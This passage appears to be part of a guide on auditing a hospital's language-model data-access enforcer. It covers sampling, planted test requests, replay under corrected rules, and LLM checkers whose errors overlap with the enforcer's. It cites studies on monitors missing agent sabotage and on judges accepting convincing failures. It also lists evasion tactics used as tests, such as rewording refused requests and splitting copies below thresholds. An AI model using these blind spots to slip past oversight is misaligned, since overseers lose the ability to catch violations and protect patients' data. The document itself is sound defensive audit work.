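How low to set the limit depends on how much harm the errors could do. PCAOB suggests that a financial auditor who relies heavily on a control might accept a failure rate of 5% or less. A sample of 59 cases with no errors is enough to support a 5% limit, but at that rate the hospital could be wrongly allowing almost 5,000 flows a month. Checking the sample of 3,000 takes 250 hours at five minutes a case. PCAOB also advises auditors to examine items individually, instead of sampling them, when they can't justify any risk of missing an error. For the hospital, that would include every release of a full patient table to a company.

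When an auditor samples some groups more heavily than others, the overall estimate needs to weight each group's error rate by the group's size. Suppose the auditor examines 600 of a month's 2,000 sensitive flows and finds six errors (1%), then examines 2,400 of the other 98,000 flows and finds 12 (0.5%). The estimate is 20 wrong decisions among the sensitive flows and 490 among the others, or 510 in total. Applying the unweighted rate of 18 errors in 3,000 to all 100,000 flows would give 600.

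Heavier sampling of small groups also makes the overall figure less precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of a language model's exam answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 answers checked, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every group got an equal share of the checks, and 2.5 when larger groups got more. The hospital may still accept a less precise overall figure to learn more about its sensitive flows. The study also shows that a model's confidence can be useful for forming groups even when it is badly calibrated, because the estimate depends on random sampling within each group, not on the confidence being right.

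The auditor won't be able to decide some sampled cases because a document or field is missing. Under the PCAOB's approach, the auditor asks whether the conclusion would change if all of these cases were errors. If there are 12 such cases in a sample of 3,000 and no other errors, the estimate ranges from zero to 400 wrong flows a month, so the auditor has to look for other evidence. The reason the documents or fields are missing may itself be a finding.

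Good results from September are weak evidence about October if somebody changed a rule in between. An auditor who checks the results every week and stops as soon as they look good will be too optimistic. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a running limit that stays valid however often the auditor checks.

### Why denials need their own sample

An auditor can sample denials separately, because a sample of allowed flows contains none and a mixed sample may contain very few. The US health department's inspector general did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a study of private insurers in Medicare, the public health programme mainly for older people. The inspector general took a random sample of 250 refusals to authorise treatment and 250 refusals to pay for it, all issued by 15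 large insurers in one week of June 2019. Medical coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined some of the medical records.

HHS OIG found that 13% of the refused treatment requests and 18% of the refused payments met Medicare's coverage rules. It attributes most of the wrongly refused payments to staff who overlooked something, such as a document, and to systems that were programmed or updated incorrectly. An audit of approved payments would not have found any of these errors.

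The hospital should separate its denials by cause before sampling them. A request can end without a data flow because it was refused under a rule, because the model gave no readable answer, or because the analyst withdrew it after waiting three weeks, and each cause needs a different repair.

### Auditors make mistakes too

Even an auditor who examines every flow can fail to recognise a wrong one. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

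Suppose 15 of the 3,000 sampled flows are wrong (0.5%). The auditor recognises 80% of wrong flows but also mistakenly flags 1% of the correct ones. The report will then contain 12 real errors and about 30 false ones, an apparent error rate of 1.4%. Choi and colleagues give a correction for this, which in terms of errors is:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

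Here that is (1.4% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or about 0.5%. The correction only works if somebody has measured the auditor's error rates, for example on cases a panel has already settled. Those measurements add uncertainty that auditing more flows cannot remove.

A sample in which the auditor finds no errors also needs a correction for the errors the auditor misses. If the auditor recognises only 80% of wrong flows, finding none in 3,000 cases is consistent with up to about 125 wrong flows instead of 100.

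A colleague who rechecks the 42 flagged cases will remove most of the false alarms. The three missed errors are among the 2,958 cases that passed, so the colleague should also recheck a random sample of those. Neither the auditor nor the colleague should see the enforcer's answer before forming a view. In the test of VeriWeave Govern on European law, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues hid the systems' answers and their own provisional labels from the two annotators. The provisional labels differed from the annotators' shared answer in 30 of 150 cases, and in all 30 the label was "review" where the annotators would have allowed the action. If a hospital lets the enforcer's developers write the answer key, the accuracy score may only reflect how closely the enforcer matches the developers' own caution.

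### Planted requests

Random samples of real traffic are a weak test of whether the enforcer stops forbidden requests, because most people don't make any. In a month without forbidden requests, software that allowed everything would make no mistakes. So the auditor can also plant requests whose correct answers are known in advance.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tests eligibility decisions by submitting fictitious applications. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes such a test of subsidised health insurance. The federal marketplace approved all four fictitious applications for 2024. Of the 20 fictitious applicants for 2025, 18 still had coverage that September, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in subsidies. The marketplace had asked for documents for some of the 2024 applicants, but it gave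 them coverage even though GAO sent none. Data flows approved on a condition can likewise go ahead when the condition hasn't been met.

GAO warns that these results can't be generalised to everyone who enrols, and the same limit applies to the hospital test. If the enforcer allows five of 100 planted requests, it fails on 5% of the tricks the auditor thought of, which isn't its error rate in normal use.

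The hospital can plant requests for a table of invented patients. This includes the enforcement point in the test, and a wrongly allowed request harms nobody. Pairs of requests that differ in one fact are especially useful, such as a copy to a domestic region and the same copy to a foreign one. The auditor should also resubmit a refused request in friendlier words, and split a large copy into two that each stay below a threshold. Some planted requests should be permissible, to catch an enforcer that refuses too much. Only the auditor should hold the list of planted requests, and the hospital must leave them out of its ordinary statistics.

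### Replaying old decisions under a corrected policy

Once an audit finds a faulty rule, the hospital needs to identify every flow the rule affected. Suppose the export rules have listed cloud region 9 as domestic since March, although it is abroad. The auditor takes the recorded inputs of all 700,000 flows allowed since then and runs them through the corrected rules. If 340 answers change from "allow" to "send to a person", those 340 flows need investigating. They aren't all wrong, since the committee might have approved many of them. The enforcement point's records show which of the 340 copies took place.

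The auditor still needs the replay under the old rules, which shows whether the software did what the policy required at the time. If a label was wrong rather than a rule, the auditor keeps the old rules and corrects the label. The corrected replay can also reveal denied requests that should have been approved, and the hospital can invite those requesters to apply again.

Companies already use a similar method to predict the effects of a change. Engineers at Uber built a simulator after an accidental change to an access policy left Uber Eats customers unable to modify orders. The simulator runs past access attempts through both the current and the proposed policy and lists the differences. It reruns the current policy instead of using the logged answers because those may come from an older policy. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call such a list a decision diff, and recommend that somebody inspect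 the cases that are newly allowed, sent for review or denied before a new policy takes effect.

Tools built for prediction may not suit tracing past errors. Uber keeps each distinct combination of person, action and resource only once and drops the time and frequency, so its log couldn't identify every copy the hospital has to recall. Uber also can't yet replay rules that depend on attributes looked up at the time of the request. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* looks back only 90 days and fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries. In the region 9 example, both would miss most of the period since March. The hospital avoids these limits if its decision records include the values each rule used and it keeps those records long enough.

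### Comparing decisions before and after a model update

Before the hospital replaces a language model, it should give both versions the same requests and compare the answers case by case. Suppose that, of 500 requests with settled answers, the new model corrects 14 of the old model's errors and makes four new ones. The other 482 cases don't help distinguish the models. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, so the new model is probably more accurate on requests like these. But if the 14 corrected errors were wrongly denied requests and the four new ones allow patient tables to be sent abroad, the hospital should keep the old model or add a rule that catches the four.

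Using another language model to mark the answers can mislead an auditor. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 programming tasks. Software tests could show whether the code worked, and three language models judged the same code. In eight comparisons, a judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't establish. The judges also tended to accept more of the failed solutions when they came from more capable agents, perhaps because those agents' mistakes look more convincing.

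Correcting the judges with error rates measured on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li therefore recommends that audits compare both versions' current outputs on the same tasks. The hospital's auditors would have to label some of the new model's answers themselves, even if they had studied the old model's thoroughly.

### Models that check the log

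An auditor with a new question about old decisions may have to reread thousands of long records. In October 2026, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues tested a way to avoid this (*Write Once, Check Many*, 2026). A language model reads each record once and writes a ledger, a short factual account of what happened, without being given the policies that will be checked later. For each new policy, a second call to the model then checks compliance using only the ledger.

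They used 900 records of AI agents at work on tasks such as managing email and serving customers, with Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model, as both writer and reader. Scripts determined the correct answers from the agents' tool logs. Accuracy here is the chance that the model gives a record that breaks the policy a higher suspicion score than one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Task | Model reads the ledger | Same model reads the full record |
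|---|---|---|
| Policies about one action, customer service | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| Policies that combine several facts, office tasks | 0.777 | 0.706 |
| Sabotage while operating a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 |

The ledger did significantly better on four of the eight sets of policies, with no difference detected on the other four. On the office policies that combine several facts, it also beat a 31-billion-parameter model that read the full records (0.713). Checking eight policies on an office record took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without one. Checking a single policy took slightly more tokens with the ledger.

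The ledger fails when it leaves out facts that a policy depends on, as in the sabotage test, where the evidence was in long files and command outputs. Ledgers also did worse on two policies about message content, and they sometimes didn't show whether the user or the agent had taken an action. Later checks that rely on the ledger can't take omitted facts into account, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original records. They didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger's writer.

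These scores are good enough to help an auditor search for violations, but not to decide whether a particular flow is one. On the office policies that combine facts, the ledger method caught 60% of violations with a false alarm rate of at most 10%. If 100 of the hospital's 100,000 allowed flows were wrong and the rates stayed the same, the method would flag 60 of them, along with as many as 10,000 correct flows.

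The hospital may need such a model less than it first appears, because its decision records already have separate fields for recipient, destination and rule results, which an ordinary database query can check exactly. In the experiment, a simple script did better than the ledger on single-action policies when the logs recorded the details of each action, but the script was close to guessing on customer service policies that combined facts. A model would be most useful for reading project descriptions and the committee's written reasons, but the ledger was weak at judging the content of messages.

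### When the checker shares the enforcer's errors

If one language model (the enforcer) makes the decisions and another checks them, both may misread the same consent form in the same way. Suppose the enforcer has wrongly allowed 100 flows, and the checker normally misses 10% of errors. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the enforcer's, it misses ten of the wrong flows. If it shares the enforcer's misreading in 60 cases and misses 10% of the other 40, it misses 64, and the two models' agreement may falsely reassure the auditor.

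Models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is more common among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Using a different supplier therefore helps, but only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that the two types were largely wrong in the same places, even in the suppliers' more expensive versions. The hospital also can't solve the problem simply by adding checkers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that extra judges help less than their number suggests, and that a consistent shared error produces no contradiction to detect.

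People therefore have to examine a random sample that includes cases on which all the models agree. They can also use the sample to correct the checker's figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw share of answers an imperfect judge accepts is a biased estimate of the share that are correct, and uses cases labelled by people to measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Using a checker with this correction may save little work. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with a checker on text questions. Even under ideal conditions, the checker would have reduced the number of human labels needed for the same precision in only six of those pairings, and in none on questions with images.

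### Who audits and what access they need

The hospital's privacy office can run the monthly samples, but somebody outside the hospital should repeat part of the work. That auditor shouldn't have written the rules, sold the software or gained from the data flows. The auditor needs:

- the whole log, with keys to the contents of whichever entries the auditor selects
- the text of every policy version and a way to replay decisions
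- the transfer log, directly from the cloud provider
- the consent forms and agreements, and time with the staff who labelled the data
- permission to plant requests without telling the people who run the enforcer

When an auditor has narrow access, some results can look like faults in the log. Google Cloud's simulator, for example, reports a result as "unknown" when the person running it doesn't have permission to see a role, a policy or the members of a group. The auditor's report should separate what the hospital failed to record from what it declined to show. The auditor also needs a way to report directly to the hospital's board, because the manager responsible for the enforcer may not want to pass on bad news.

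### How affected people can contest a decision

When the system refuses a researcher's request, it should give the researcher the decision number, the rule it applied and the facts it relied on. The researcher can then point to a specific mistake, such as the system wrongly treating their university as missing from the national register. Someone who did not write the rule should decide the appeal and have the power to approve the request.

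HHS OIG reports that the Medicare insurers reversed some of their wrong denials, often after a patient or provider disputed them and sometimes after the insurers found the error themselves. But an appeal normally corrects only one decision. If an appeal at the hospital exposes a faulty rule or label, staff should replay the earlier decisions and contact everyone the fault affected.

Patients have a harder time objecting, because they usually don't know that a flow took place. The hospital could list its data recipients on the patient website and let patients ask for the decision behind a particular release. A patient's objection may show that the hospital misread the consent form, which would also affect the other 11,999 patients in the table. If the policy was right and the patient wants to withdraw consent, the hospital can stop further use of the data but may be unable to retrieve results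 that researchers have already published.

### What follows a finding

If a wrong allow could happen again, the hospital should immediately suspend the rule behind it. Other automatic decisions can continue, so the committee might review requests for copies to region 9 while the billing copy and emergency access keep running. The hospital should decide beforehand which findings trigger a suspension, since nobody wants to halt a profitable project on the day of the report. The error rate shouldn't be the only trigger, because one deliberately disguised copy may be more serious than 50 clerical errors. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the cause of an error as well as its size.

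The replay identifies the flows to recall. If the data is in the hospital's own secure environment, staff can withdraw access within minutes. If a company holds a copy, the hospital has to ask it to delete the table, its backups and any tables derived from it, and to name anyone who received them. A signed confirmation does not prove deletion, so the contract should let an auditor inspect the company's systems. A model trained on the records is harder to deal with, and the contract should cover that case before the first transfer.

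The finding may also start the GDPR's 72-hour period for notifying the authority of a breach, so the auditor should report serious errors before the final report. If the breach is likely to put patients at high risk, the hospital must normally tell them as well. To make the notice useful, the hospital should name the recipient, the data and the dates, and explain what it has and hasn't recovered.

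UK Biobank's response to the sale listings uses several of these measures. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, the charity will reopen in phases. It will review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions, monitor more actively for violations and strengthen its sanctions. Inoue argues that audit logs and secure environments need to be tied to institutions that are accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. For the hospital, that means a named person has to act on each finding by a set date, and the next audit checks whether they did.

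Before letting the software approve copies under the repaired rule again, the hospital should repeat the planted requests that exposed the fault. It should also test permissible requests that the repair might now block. For the first few months, it can check every flow the rule allows, then return to sampling once enough have proved correct.
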